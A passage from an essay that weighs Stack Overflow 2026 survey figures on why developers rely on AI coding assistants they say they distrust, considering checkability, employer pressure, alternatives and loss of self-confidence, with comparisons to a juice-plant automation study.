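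Developers seem to use AI more where they can check its work. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems, which customers rely on. In the juice plant, operators who were confident in their own skill tended to switch the automation off. Skill may have the opposite effect on programmers, because someone who knows the code well can supervise an assistant with less effort.

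The pattern may have other causes. Most developers probably spend more time on familiar code than on anything else, and mistakes in production systems are damaging and hard to check for. The experiment with dangerous commands is another reason for caution, because people who can check something don't always do so. The time calculation assumes that no mistake gets through, so a developer who misses some will overestimate how much time the assistant saves.

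Pressure from employers probably explains some of the use, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the April 2026 survey, 50 percent of senior executives and 52 percent of software architects used agents daily, compared with 40 percent of developers. Stack Overflow infers that executive sponsorship is shaping which tools companies adopt. But 38 percent of students also used agents daily, nearly the same share as developers, and most students have no boss telling them to. Some may feel a different pressure, to learn the skill so they can get hired. On the other hand, 28 percent of respondents in 2025 said that strict company rules kept them from using agents. The published questions don't cover whether developers would stop using agents if their employers let them.

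A lack of alternatives is the least convincing explanation for why developers use AI they say they don't trust. They can write the code themselves or get help elsewhere. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) found that only 1 percent used AI alone, while 58 percent used it with technical documentation. In the main 2026 survey, 83 percent looked for answers by searching online and 70 percent by asking AI.

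The alternatives could get worse with time, though. In 2025, 20 percent of developers said that using AI had made them less confident in their own problem-solving. If programmers weigh trust against self-confidence as Lee's plant operators did, those who lose confidence will rely on assistants more, even if they never trust them. They would also be worse at spotting a mistake or a planted instruction in the code they accept.
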